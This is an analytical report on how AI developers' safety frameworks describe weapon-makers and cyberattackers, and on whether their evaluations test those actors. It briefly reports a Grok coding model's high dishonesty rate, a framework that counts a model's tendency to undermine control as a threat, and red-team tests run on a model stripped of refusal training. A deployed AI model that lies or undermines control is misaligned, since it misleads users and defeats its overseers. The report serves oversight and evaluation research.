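The limit on lying is also the best argument for publishing numbers. Six days after the framework's date, the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for a new coding model, above the limit of 50 percent. AI Lab Watch pointed this out, and The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* then reported it as a violation.

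xAI wrote in the model card that the result was not a serious concern, because it did not expect people to use the coding model widely as a general assistant. It could also have cited a passage in the framework which allows that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark. But anyone who read the two documents could see that the model had exceeded the limit and ask xAI to justify the release. It would be much harder to catch Amazon in a similar breach, since critics would first have to establish who counts as a "non-subject matter expert".

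A numerical limit can therefore be useful for accountability even if it measures the wrong thing or is too lenient. xAI's answer-rate limit was public, but it was only partly useful in this way because outsiders did not have the queries and the model cards did not report a separate result for those queries.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

On December 30, 2025, xAI (2025) renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and adapted it to California's transparency law. It kept the limit of 1 in 20 and the phrase "bad actor", but replaced its definition of a catastrophic event with the state's. The state's definition covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

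A model can cause such an incident by "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. "Expert-level" describes the help, not the recipient, who could be a virologist or someone with no scientific training. The recipient's abilities still matter indirectly, because the model does not contribute to any deaths if the recipient can't follow its advice.

California's definition is narrower for cyberattacks, which count only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". It therefore excludes attacks in which a hacker directs Grok at every stage. xAI still applied stronger safeguards to requests that risked major attacks on critical infrastructure, whether a human or the model led the attack, but the human-led ones were no longer part of its particular focus. xAI was still using this version of its framework in April 2026, when it assessed a model for the *Grok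 4.20 System Card* (2026).

### The June 2026 framework

The current text, in force since June 30, 2026, does not specify a maximum answer rate, a limit on lying, a number of deaths or an amount of damage. xAI (2026) also removed the list of critical steps and the Californian definition. The company now uses the vocabulary of the European Code of Practice and decides whether each "systemic risk" is acceptable.

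As part of that decision, xAI reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and considers whether a model has reached a threshold. Unlike OpenAI, it does not list the tiers or state the thresholds, though it may have defined them internally. In August 2026, SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 was below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge, and that this indicated limited help for "an already-trained actor". That phrase is more specific than anything in the framework about weapon-makers, but it leaves out what the actor was trained in and how much training they had. Because the company has not published the thresholds, outsiders cannot check the result against them.

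xAI also changed which prompts call for stronger safeguards. In 2025, these were prompts that posed a foreseeable risk of mass violence, but in 2026 they are prompts that "demonstrate intent" to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, the new wording does not cover a user who hides the purpose of a request, while the old wording could if the request itself was dangerous. The difference may be smaller in practice, because xAI gives as an example requests for help making common chemical warfare agents, which are suspicious whatever reason the user offers.

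xAI describes cyberattackers more precisely than before. It expects AI to lower barriers for "less sophisticated actors" and to speed up the work of "well-resourced ones", including advanced persistent threat groups. These are skilled hacking teams, often linked to states, that can remain inside a network for a long time. The distinction is useful because it recognizes that a model can make an attack possible for one person and merely faster for another. However, a talented hacker with no money fits neither description.

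Neither description is part of a limit. xAI now considers frontier models able to give "meaningful uplift" in several stages of a cyberattack, including reconnaissance and exploit development. Unlike the wording of Microsoft's thresholds, this phrase describes what current models can already do and doesn't lead to any particular rating or safeguard.

xAI plans to maintain a "Security Goal" that lists the attackers its defences against theft should stop, including sophisticated non-state groups, insiders and state-sponsored actors. It has no equivalent list for people who might build a weapon. But it now mentions "human uplift studies" among its possible tests, and it would have to choose whom to recruit for one. It has also written risk scenarios that cover causes, harms and safeguards. If those scenarios describe the actors, xAI could publish that part without revealing how to carry out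 an attack.

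## NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver, Magic and Chinese developers

G42 and Magic describe who might build a biological weapon, and Magic also specifies a budget and a deadline for one of the cyberattackers it describes. NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver set no capability thresholds and say little about attackers. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, made the "threat source" one of three parts of their method for analysing risk.

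| Developer | Weapon-maker | Cyberattacker |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | "an individual with only introductory biology experience"; nobody for novel weapons | Nobody |
| Magic | "non-expert malicious actor" or "expert" | "malicious expert actor" or a "talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" |
| NVIDIA | Nobody | Nobody |
| Cohere | Weapons not covered | Someone misusing a business's own system, by implication |
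| Naver | "people deliberately manipulating these systems" in 2024; nobody in 2026 | Same |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | "External malicious actors" | Three kinds of attacker, and a "semi-knowledgeable malicious actor" in one test |

### G42: a beginner in biology

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, launched its framework in February 2025 (The National, *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern*, 2025). According to the text METR reproduces, a model reaches the biological threshold if it enables "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon. G42's examples of such help include detailed advice and the automation of biological processes.

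The phrase is quite specific. It describes one person in a known field and sets both a minimum level of skill ("introductory biology experience") and a maximum ("only"). Two assessors would probably agree that a cook who has never studied biology falls below this level and that a microbiology graduate is above it.

They might still disagree about what counts as introductory. It could mean school biology or a first-year university course with laboratory sessions, and "experience" suggests practical work without clearly requiring it. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quoted in March 2025, was more specific about a similar actor, giving an "introductory undergraduate biology course" as an example of basic training. OpenAI dropped the example in April 2025.

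G42 does not say how much money, equipment or time the beginner has, or what tools the beginner would have without the model. It refers only to "developing" a weapon, so it is unclear whether the beginner must also be able to produce and spread it.

G42's threshold is also harder to reach than Microsoft's high level because it specifies a beginner. A model that could guide a microbiology graduate, but not a beginner, through growing a known pathogen would probably reach Microsoft's high level but not G42's threshold.

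A model can also reach G42's threshold by "facilitating the design of novel biological weapons" that could do substantially more damage. G42 doesn't specify who the model must help, so help to a leading virologist counts as much as help to a student. "Facilitating" is a low standard, since a model could make one step of the design easier without making the weapon possible. G42 may have left out the actor because it was thinking of biological design tools, which it mentions in the same passage and which mainly specialists use.

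The cyber threshold does not specify a threat actor either. It covers automating powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" that could cause critical damage. Every target is one or the other, so the phrase excludes nothing, and the threshold depends on the words "powerful" and "critical".

G42's website summary shortens the biological threshold to "Potential misuse in biological weapon development", which no longer mentions a beginner. G42 credits METR and SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, with helping to develop the framework. G42 planned to work on "capability definitions" in the first six months, but METR was still quoting the original wording in December 2025.

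### Magic: experts, non-experts and a student with $1 million

Magic's biological threshold is met if, with the model's help, either a "non-expert malicious actor" can synthesise a viable pandemic agent or an expert can synthesise a novel biological threat.

Everyone is either an expert or a non-expert, so no actor falls between the two descriptions, but the threshold requires a novel weapon only for experts. Suppose a model helps a plant virologist make a known virus that could cause a pandemic. The model meets the threshold if the virologist counts as a non-expert in human diseases, but not if they count as an expert, because the virus isn't novel. Calling someone an expert can therefore make a model seem safer, as it can in Microsoft's framework.

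Magic reduces this problem by also describing the threshold more generally, as expert-level guidance that makes bioweapon development more accessible or its results more severe. A cautious assessor could rely on that description in the virologist's case. The part about experts is also quite broad because, unlike OpenAI's Critical threshold, it does not require a novel threat to be highly dangerous.

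For cyberattacks, Magic lists conditions that a model could meet:

- It cuts the cost for a "malicious expert actor" of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure to a tenth or less.
- It gives access to classified information from a major government that was not accessible before.
- It gives a "talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, after three months and $1 million in compute.

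Magic separates the conditions with semicolons, without an "and" or "or". Magic probably means that any one of them is enough, since they concern such different people and targets.

Magic defines the expert in its cost condition no better than other developers define theirs, but the factor of ten partly compensates. An assessor who knows that a certain kind of flaw costs $500,000 to find can check whether the model brings the cost down to $50,000. Magic doesn't specify which tools to use for comparison. If it uses the tools available just before each release, two successive models that each cut the cost to a fifth would together cut it to one twenty-fifth without either meeting the condition. Google's framework had a similar tenfold condition in early 2025 and avoided this problem by using the AI tools of 2024 as a fixed baseline.

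Magic describes the student in unusual detail, giving a skill level, field, deadline and budget. The student's field is computer science, whereas Amazon's "moderately skilled actor" has an undergraduate understanding of hacking. "Talented" is vague, but much less so than "low-skilled". An earlier version of Anthropic's weapons threshold also gave the attackers up to a year and an unspecified amount of funding.

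With these details, Magic could test something close to the scenario. It could recruit strong computer science students, give them the model and a copy of a power company's network, and see how many break in within three months. Ten students might use $10 million in compute, which is a lot for a start-up. Magic could instead give them less and estimate what the full budget would add.

The budget also has a less obvious effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt costs $100,000 in compute and has an independent 5 percent chance of success. The student can afford ten attempts, so the chance of at least one success is:

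1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If the price of compute then halves, the student can afford twenty attempts, and the chance rises to about 64 percent. A model below the threshold at release could therefore meet it a year later without changing. A moving baseline has the opposite effect.

Few students have $1 million to spend on an attack, so Magic's description better fits a criminal group that has money from earlier crimes and one competent programmer. Such a group could also buy stolen passwords or hire a hacker, but Magic's budget covers only compute.

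Magic calls these capability levels "illustrative". It promised to develop detailed evaluations with experts before deploying frontier coding models, and those evaluations could describe the actors differently.

### NVIDIA: a score for the product

Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how NVIDIA scores the risk of all its AI products, including robots and image recognition software. They wrote in August 2025 that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, so a model that only equalled them would not count.

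NVIDIA first gives a product a score from 1 to 5 on each of three criteria. The highest of the three becomes the product's model risk score. These are some of the examples:

| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment | Object detection, translation | Only answers requests |
| 2 | Education, manufacturing | Text generation, speech synthesis | Deterministic agent |
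| 3 | Healthcare, transport | Molecule discovery | Non-deterministic agent |
| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
| 5 | No example | "Wide-variety of undefined capabilities" | Autonomous agent without user approval |

A frontier model automatically scores 5 because nobody can list everything it might do. An independent committee, such as NVIDIA's ethics committee, must then approve a detailed risk assessment. NVIDIA can lower the score by restricting the model to a well-defined use, but not through ordinary safeguards.

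NVIDIA's first score does not depend on the threat actor, which makes it easy to apply because assessors do not have to agree on who counts as a novice before they send a frontier model to the committee. The score works less well for specialised products. A model that designs new molecules for drug companies scores 3 if it only answers requests, and at that level engineering teams document the tests and safeguards without a senior manager's approval. Yet the model could be very useful to a chemist who wanted to design a poison. A threshold based on help to experts might catch such a model.

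The detailed assessment scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other four terms is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for harm that is longer lasting, faster, harder to detect or less predictable. None of them directly measures how many people are hurt, so a permanent minor harm can get a higher score for duration than a temporary disaster.

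The formula has no place to record assumptions about the attacker, which can affect the score only indirectly, mainly through frequency. Suppose an assessor scores the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The harm is permanent (2), rapid (1), hard to detect (1) and random (2), so the two brackets multiply to 9. An assessor who assumes that only a few virologists could use the model's advice might choose a frequency of 1, for a total of 9. Another who assumes that thousands of biology students could use it might choose 3, for a total of 27.

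Simkin and colleagues come closest to describing an attacker in a template for disinformation, which lists an "adversarial prompt" as the source of the hazard. Such a prompt could come from a teenager or a government propaganda office, so the term does not identify the attacker. The template gives this hazard an initial score of 49, which is presumably only an illustration because the formula cannot produce it (the possible scores jump from 48 to 64).

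NVIDIA lists cyberattacks and CBRN weapons among the possible hazards of frontier models, but again doesn't name a threat actor. It plans to test such models against "extreme but plausible scenarios". To write those scenarios for a real frontier model, it would have to decide who the attacker is.

### Cohere: misuse inside a business

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, considers harm in the places where its customers use them. In its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025) rates four examples by likelihood and severity:

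| Harm | Cause | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination when a model summarises job applications | Unintentional | High | High |
| Insecure code for a company's software | Unintentional | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Stories involving child sexual abuse | Malicious | Low | Very high |
| Code for malware | Malicious | Low | High to very high |

Cohere considers both malicious uses unlikely because businesses usually control how people may use "internal assets". It therefore seems to imagine a malicious employee whose employer sets rules and may be watching. It does not describe this person's skill, so someone who asks for malware might be an accountant who couldn't run it or a programmer who could have written it without help.

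The assumption about employers does not fit all of Cohere's business. Its customers also use the models to support their own customers and to answer questions from "external stakeholders", who are not employees. Many users start by building applications through Cohere's API before moving to more advanced arrangements, and a criminal posing as a small software company would have no honest employer to stop them. Cohere monitors for malicious requests and blocks abusive accounts where it can see how people use its models. In fully private installations, it has no access to the customer's data, so the customer has to do the monitoring.

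Cohere writes that the same models would have a "different risk profile" in a consumer chatbot. This is a reasonable way to account for the actor, because the number of anonymous users affects how many of them are dangerous. But Cohere never specifies whether "low" means one case per customer, per year or per million users, so two assessors could accept the same rating and expect very different amounts of misuse.

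Cohere sets no thresholds for catastrophic risks because, it argues, research on them is immature and often lacks a clear threat model. It says studies of biological risk look at access to information but neglect the other steps that lead to an attack, and do not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet.

These objections are partly about the actor, who may have the right information but lack materials, a laboratory or practical skill. A threshold that ignores those things will exaggerate the danger. The objections are also reasons to write better thresholds. Controlled trials like the ones Amazon describes could supply the missing comparison. Anthropic's requirement that people be able to deploy a weapon covers more of the steps needed for an attack than a threshold based only on information.

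To release a model, Cohere requires tests to show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions, a "bright line" it uses instead of a threshold. This rule may share a weakness of xAI's answer-rate limit, since a model could pass by refusing as often as before even if its answers had become more useful to a weapon-maker.

### Naver: from authorised users to protected people

Naver, a South Korean internet company, published its first framework in June 2024. Naver (2024) described misuse as "people deliberately manipulating these systems to catastrophic effect" and gave biochemical weapons as an example. This description separates misuse from accidents by intent, but it doesn't specify the people's skill, resources or group size.

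The company said more about the people it would trust. It classified systems by their purpose and by how much they needed safeguards:

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy and monitor | Withhold until safeguards are in place |
| Special purpose | Open only to "authorized users" | Do not deploy |

Naver said on its website that a system for developing biochemical materials would be available only to users with "specific qualifications", but did not list them. If they include a degree or a job in chemistry, they exclude most beginners but admit the people best able to misuse the system. Naver would need other checks to catch a malicious chemist, because qualifications show that someone can do the work safely but are weak evidence of their intentions.

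On July 7, 2026, Naver replaced this text with its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which no longer mentions biochemical weapons, authorised users or people who manipulate systems on purpose. Naver now starts with three potential victims (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") and considers threats to life and physical safety, economic losses and unjust discrimination for each, which gives nine categories of risk.

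Naver bases the level of protection on the area in which a service operates, how widely people use it and how large its impact could be. It takes the strictest measures for services that have a high expected impact and operate in areas that South Korea's AI Basic Act classes as high-impact. These measures include an assessment before launch and continued testing afterwards.

An attack using one of Naver's services would presumably count as a risk to the life and physical safety of members of society, but Naver gives assessors no guidance on who might carry it out. Its closest reference to an attacker is a mention of economic harm from "external factors", which could include power cuts as well as thieves.

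This approach suits some of Naver's work. The company increasingly builds services from several models, including other developers', and a service such as a shopping assistant is more likely to mislead a customer than to help a terrorist. But Naver also develops its own language models, and the new text gives it less reason than the old one did to consider whether those models could help someone make a weapon.

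### Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI: the threat source

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. They analyse each risk in three parts:

- deployment environment: the conditions in which someone uses the model
- threat source: who or what causes the harm
- enabling capability: what the model must be able to do

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* website lists a threat source for each of four kinds of risk. The source of misuse is "External malicious actors", and the source of loss of control is a model's own tendency to undermine control. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement, and systemic risks come from a mismatch between technology and institutions.

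This is useful because it makes assessors specify the threat source, which Google and OpenAI don't do in some of their cyber thresholds. But "external malicious actors" doesn't specify the actors' skill or resources, and "external" seems to exclude a malicious employee of the developer, whereas Anthropic and Meta both consider misuse from inside the company.

The laboratory gave more detail when it applied the method to 18 models from other developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the section on cyberattacks describes three kinds of attacker:

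| Attacker | Use of AI |
|---|---|
| Attackers of unstated skill | Automating attacks to reach more victims at a lower cost |
| "highly skilled attackers" | Breaking into well-defended, valuable targets from start to finish |
| "well-resourced organizations", such as state-sponsored actors | Running large, stealthy campaigns against several strategic targets at once |

The deployment environments add detail about resources. One is anonymous criminal hosting, another is a network of more than 50 hijacked or controlled computers in different places, and the last is a secret state operation with its own stock of zero-days. Separating the attacker from the environment allows for a skilled person with poor equipment or an unskilled person with access to a criminal network, whereas Microsoft's "well-resourced and expert" attacker combines skill and resources.

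However, the laboratory does not say which attackers go with which environments, and it does not define "highly skilled" or "well-resourced". It gives the mass attackers' aim but not their level of skill, so they could be beginners using a ready-made tool or professionals expanding a business.

The laboratory introduced a fourth attacker for its first cyber test, a "semi-knowledgeable malicious actor" who uses an AI agent to attack known vulnerabilities more efficiently and precisely. "Semi-knowledgeable" excludes complete beginners and leading experts but covers almost everyone in between, from a student who has read about hacking to a network administrator with ten years of experience.

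In the test, the model worked alone, without a semi-knowledgeable person to help it. The testers told it to act as "a skilled cybersecurity professional" and gave it one run at each of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, with up to three answers and 30 messages per run. They chose prompts that contained only the essential information. For one challenge, they show an alternative prompt hinting that the attacker could exploit the list of permitted inputs. A semi-knowledgeable person might well notice something like that and tell the model.

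The test therefore provides stronger evidence about this actor when a model succeeds than when it fails. A semi-knowledgeable person could probably use a model to solve any challenge it can solve alone, but might also succeed with a model that fails alone, particularly by suggesting a new approach or continuing past 30 messages. The test also changes the meaning of "environment" to an isolated computer with hacking tools and internet access, which describes how the testers ran the model rather than the attacker's resources.

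The laboratory assigns models to green, yellow and red zones. Yellow lines represent threat scenarios that call for stronger safeguards, and red lines represent unacceptable outcomes that require halting development or deployment. Under the method, a yellow line should combine an environment, a threat source and a capability, so considering a different attacker could move the line.

For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and wrote that any further claim would need "detailed threat modeling". Its overview of these tests mentions "threat actors" who face technical barriers but does not describe their training. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February 2026 for five areas of risk, which did not include biological and chemical weapons.

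## What the developers' own tests show about the actors they had in mind

The most direct way to test a threshold about a "non-subject matter expert" is to run a controlled trial with such people. Developers more often ask the model questions that experts find difficult and compare its score with the experts'. Amazon has done both, but did not report how much training the trial participants had. Meta used almost the same tests for low-skilled and high-skilled actors. xAI mentioned a terrorist group in a model card but did not describe its members' skills.

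### Amazon's weapons tests

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, July 2025) describes how Amazon tested its most capable model at the time. An outside evaluator, Nemesys Insights, chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and the delivery of biological agents. Three subject-matter experts scored each response.

Nova Premier refused 17 percent of the prompts, partly deflected 18 percent and answered the other 78 prompts directly. These answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. The experts thought the model should definitely have refused 44 of the prompts it answered.

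Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats. This is a reasonable reading of the scores, since a non-expert needs much more than accurate information. However, Krishna and colleagues do not report that anyone with less training tried to use the answers. The same completeness score could mean different things for different users, because an expert may fill in a missing step that a beginner would not notice.

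Amazon came much closer to testing the actor described in its threshold when it evaluated a later model, Nova 2.0 Lite. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Nemesys uplift study with nearly 800 participants. The study found the model below the overall CBRN threshold, but in the radiological part, the model's help improved "the scientific and technical components of attack planning". The prompts Nemesys wrote for Nova Premier had covered only biology, so they could not have revealed this. Amazon responded by extending its filters and monitoring.

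Krishna and colleagues do not report the participants' education, their tasks, the size of the uplift or what the comparison group could use. They call the study both an uplift study and a "red-teaming exercise", which usually means trying to make a model misbehave. The result is little evidence about a medicinal chemist if most participants had no scientific training, but if most were science graduates, it is much stronger evidence that the model would not enable an untrained person to build a weapon.

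Even 800 people can be too few to rule out a moderate effect. Suppose Amazon divided them equally among four kinds of weapon, and then into groups with and without the model. Each group would have 100 people. If about half of each group succeeded at a task, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between them would be:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.14

A real gain of 10 percentage points could easily go undetected. Amazon may have used a better design, such as giving every participant tasks on several weapons, but outsiders can't know unless Amazon publishes it.

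Amazon's safeguards may also have affected the result. Amazon wrote that the chemical, biological and nuclear findings confirmed the effectiveness of its "existing safety systems", which suggests that participants used the model with at least some safeguards in place. Some may have failed because the model refused to help, so the result is better evidence about the product Amazon released than about what a non-expert with a working jailbreak could do.

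### From "non-subject matter expert" to "non-expert"

Both papers shorten the "non-subject matter expert" in Amazon's weapons threshold to "non-expert", which suggests someone with less training. A medicinal chemist could fit Amazon's phrase but would hardly count as a non-expert in a study of chemical synthesis.

If Amazon recruited people to fit the shorter phrase, it would probably choose less skilled participants, which would make the threshold more permissive. Neither paper presents the new wording as a change of policy, and Amazon probably meant it as shorthand. But it would be safer to use the framework's exact phrase when deciding whom to recruit.

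The difference is larger for cyberattacks, where the framework describes the actor as "moderately skilled". In the 2026 paper, Krishna and colleagues define the threshold as enabling "a non-expert" to discover and exploit valuable vulnerabilities, then conclude that the model would not enable "moderately skilled actors" to do so. Non-experts also include people who have never studied security, who are not moderately skilled.

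The conclusion is the stronger of the two statements. A model that cannot help a moderately skilled person find and exploit a serious flaw probably cannot help a beginner do it either, so Amazon's finding would cover both. The paper's definition also omits the framework's condition that the actor automate the exploitation. That omission makes the threshold easier to reach, while the less skilled actor makes it harder.

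### Professionals in place of moderately skilled attackers

Amazon used professionals to test whether its models would help moderately skilled attackers. For Nova Premier, the company's own cybersecurity teams tried to produce malware that would evade detection and had the model look for flaws in old versions of open-source software. They concluded that the model met Amazon's safety requirements.

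For Nova 2.0 Lite, expert teams used Hack The Box, a service that provides networks for practicing attacks. They first let the model work alone, then gave it more context where it failed, and then worked alongside it. The only improvement they saw was a marginal one in cloud security testing, which they put at within 10 percent of a "human baseline". Krishna and colleagues do not say whose performance set that baseline.

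A small gain for a professional doesn't show how much a student would gain, because the student has more room to improve but may be worse at directing the model.

Amazon tested Nova 2.0 Lite on the Cybench hacking challenges, where it solved 10 percent without guidance and 15 percent when the testers supplied intermediate steps. Amazon also reviewed individual attempts and found that the model could recover stolen data from network traffic only with manual guidance. These results suggest that a complete beginner would have struggled to use the model for an attack, but they are weaker evidence about a student who knows which steps to suggest.

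### Meta's tests for low and high skill

Meta distinguishes between high- and low-skill actors in its framework, but its tests of Muse Spark hardly separate them. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, lists nine kinds of chemical and biological evaluation. Meta counts eight as evidence about both the outcome for low- and moderate-skilled actors and the one for high-skilled actors making weapons equivalent to known ones. The ninth, on biodesign tools, applies only to high-skilled actors. Meta ran all nine on the model alone, without testing how much it helped people of either skill level.

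One of the shared evaluations is ABC Bench, in which a model designs DNA fragments, disguises them from screening systems and writes instructions for a laboratory robot. Meta describes computational tasks like these as most relevant to "higher-skilled actors", yet it also counts the results towards the outcome involving less skilled ones. Meta does not explain why, but it may have reasoned that a model able to do the whole task could make up for the skill those actors lack.

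The evaluations closest to Meta's threat scenarios cover the bottlenecks in an attack. Meta and outside specialists wrote 44 tasks. Experts wrote a points-based grading guide for each task, and an AI model graded the answers. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned an average of at least 50 percent of the points and "likely enabling" at 70 percent or more.

| Kind of task | Muse Spark, at least "possibly enabling" | Best open-weight model tested |
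|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Operational work, such as planning and avoiding detection | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

Meta tested a version of Muse Spark without most of its safety training, instructed it not to refuse, and added a request for a complete operating procedure to every question. These choices help show what the model can do, but a beginner might not think to ask for a complete procedure. Meta gave the model no tools or internet access, so a user with both could get better answers.

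The grading is especially hard to interpret for a low-skilled actor. The guides listed "critical failure" conditions, but Meta left them out of its results because experts disagreed about how to define them. An answer could therefore earn 70 percent of the points despite a mistake that would ruin the attempt. Such an answer could still be "likely enabling" for a well-trained chemist, who might notice the mistake and benefit from the rest, but a member of a low-skilled cell might follow the instructions and fail.

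Meta also asked other consultants to review some of the model's answers. They agreed that, without safeguards, the model could lower barriers for "external threat actors", a phrase that again does not specify how skilled the actors are.

Meta rated the model high risk before safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to "one or more" of its chemical and biological threat scenarios, but it did not identify which ones. After adding refusals, monitoring and other safeguards, it rated the remaining risk moderate or lower and released the model. Meta did not fully assess the outcome in which high-skilled actors develop weapons with novel capabilities, although it thought the risk might be similar. It left the full assessment for future releases.

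Under this cautious approach, not knowing whom the model would help matters less, because Meta has to apply safeguards if the model could help any of the actors. It would matter more if Meta wanted to rate a model moderate without safeguards, because Meta would then have to rule out a substantial contribution for every actor in its scenarios.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* reached the same conclusion about chemical and biological risks for a later version of the model. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, published in July 2026, kept the high rating for both low- to moderate-skilled and high-skilled actors. Meta repeated its tests of scientific ability for Muse Spark 1.1 but referred readers to the original report for the bottleneck tasks. With safeguards, the remaining risk was again moderate or lower.

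### A cyber rating without an attacker

Meta rated the original Muse Spark moderate for cyberattacks. The model solved 70 percent of isolated hacking tasks but none of ten attacks that required moving through several computers. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 92.9 percent on Cybench, up from 65.4 percent, and reproduced 59 percent of the known software flaws in another benchmark, up from 43.5 percent. It still completed only 0.5 percent of the attacks across several computers.

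On this evidence, Meta could not rule out high risk before safeguards, partly because outside developers could now connect the model to their own tools. Meta's cyber scenarios do not describe an attacker, so it is unclear from the rating whether the model would mainly help beginners or professionals.

Irregular, a security company that supplied some of Meta's tests, concluded in *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model "notably boosts the performance of highly skilled practitioners" but is less suited to helping "low-capability threat actors". This was because the model did worse on tasks that required long coordination or decisions under time pressure. A professional can take over those parts of an attack, but a beginner usually cannot.

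In Meta's description of Irregular's tests, an AI agent works alone, so the conclusion about practitioners was probably inferred from the model's strengths and weaknesses. That conclusion is still more useful than a rating by itself. For example, if Amazon's threshold applied to this model, help that only highly skilled practitioners could use would not count toward it.

The conclusion may not hold for long. Meta's October announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026), describes a more capable series of models that keep working towards difficult goals, try other approaches and get past obstacles. If those improvements carry over to hacking, a beginner would need to contribute less.

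### Actors in Grok's model cards

The Grok 4 model card of August 2025 contains a rare description of a possible weapon-maker, "a hypothetical terrorist group" that uses AI to help synthesise chemical weapons. xAI explains that the group would need a model with advanced scientific knowledge, but does not specify how much the group itself knows. It might consist of beginners who need the model to plan everything, or of chemists who need help with one reaction.

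The example explains why xAI tests a model's scientific abilities as well as its willingness to help, but it does not describe whom xAI might recruit for a trial. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described training the model to refuse requests that "lower the barriers" to developing CBRN or cyber weapons. What counts as a barrier depends on the person, since a purification step may stop a student but not an industrial chemist.

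Two findings about Grok models mention more specific actors. The passage that xAI removed from the Grok 4 card reported a plausible risk involving a "non-expert", and SpaceXAI's statement about Grok 4.6 reported limited help to an "already-trained actor". These findings concern different people, so both could be true of the same model, and the difference between them does not necessarily show progress.

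If Microsoft published only its risk ratings and not the underlying tests, the ratings would have a similar limitation, because a high rating for CBRN weapons covers help to both experts and medium-skilled actors.

### From an expert's score to a novice's success

Very few of these tests involve people who clearly match the actor in the threshold:

| Actor in the framework | What the developer tested | Match |
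|---|---|---|
| Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" | Answers from Nova Premier, graded by experts | None |
| Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" | Nearly 800 people and Nova 2.0 Lite | Unclear, since their training is unreported |
| Amazon's "moderately skilled actor" | Professionals working with the Nova models | Poor, since professionals are more skilled |
| Meta's "low or moderate skill" cells | Muse Spark's own answers and actions | None |
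| Meta's "high-skilled" groups | Muse Spark's own answers and actions | None, though expert scores are a closer comparison |

Developers fill the gap with an inference. The Virology Capabilities Test is a good example because Amazon and Meta both used it. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29 percent and Muse Spark 49.7 percent, both above the expert average of 22.1 percent. To get from such a score to the claim that a novice could make a biological weapon, an assessor has to assume that:

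1. the questions cover the knowledge that the weapon requires
2. the novice would know what to ask
3. the novice could recognise a wrong answer, or would rarely get one
4. the novice could carry out the instructions in a laboratory
5. the novice could not have done as well without the model

Both models scored above the experts, but Amazon placed its model below the threshold, while Meta rated its model, Muse Spark, high risk. The companies evidently did not treat outscoring the experts as decisive. The difference in their conclusions could be due to Muse Spark's higher score, the companies' other tests or their different thresholds.

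A model can also look better or worse than an expert depending on the benchmark. Nova 2.0 Lite beat the average expert in virology, but it scored 49 percent on the laboratory protocols in ProtocolQA, against 79 percent for human experts.

Recognising mistakes and carrying out instructions are where a novice differs most from an expert. Suppose a project has *n* steps, and the model's advice on each step is correct with probability *a*. The user notices and fixes a share *c* of the wrong answers, and can carry out a correct instruction with probability *h*. If the steps are independent:

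success = [(a + (1 − a) × c) × h]ⁿ

Here is the result for five steps, with invented numbers:

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers that are correct (*a*) | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers the user fixes (*c*) | 90% | 0% |
| Correct instructions the user can carry out (*h*) | 95% | 60% |
| Chance of completing all five steps | 70% | 2.5% |

A benchmark measures only *a*, which is the same for both people. Even if the model's answers were always correct, the novice would finish only about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). The novice would do better if the model could also teach practical skills, for instance by explaining why an experiment failed. Written questions test part of that ability, but they don't test whether a novice can describe the failure well enough to get a useful answer.

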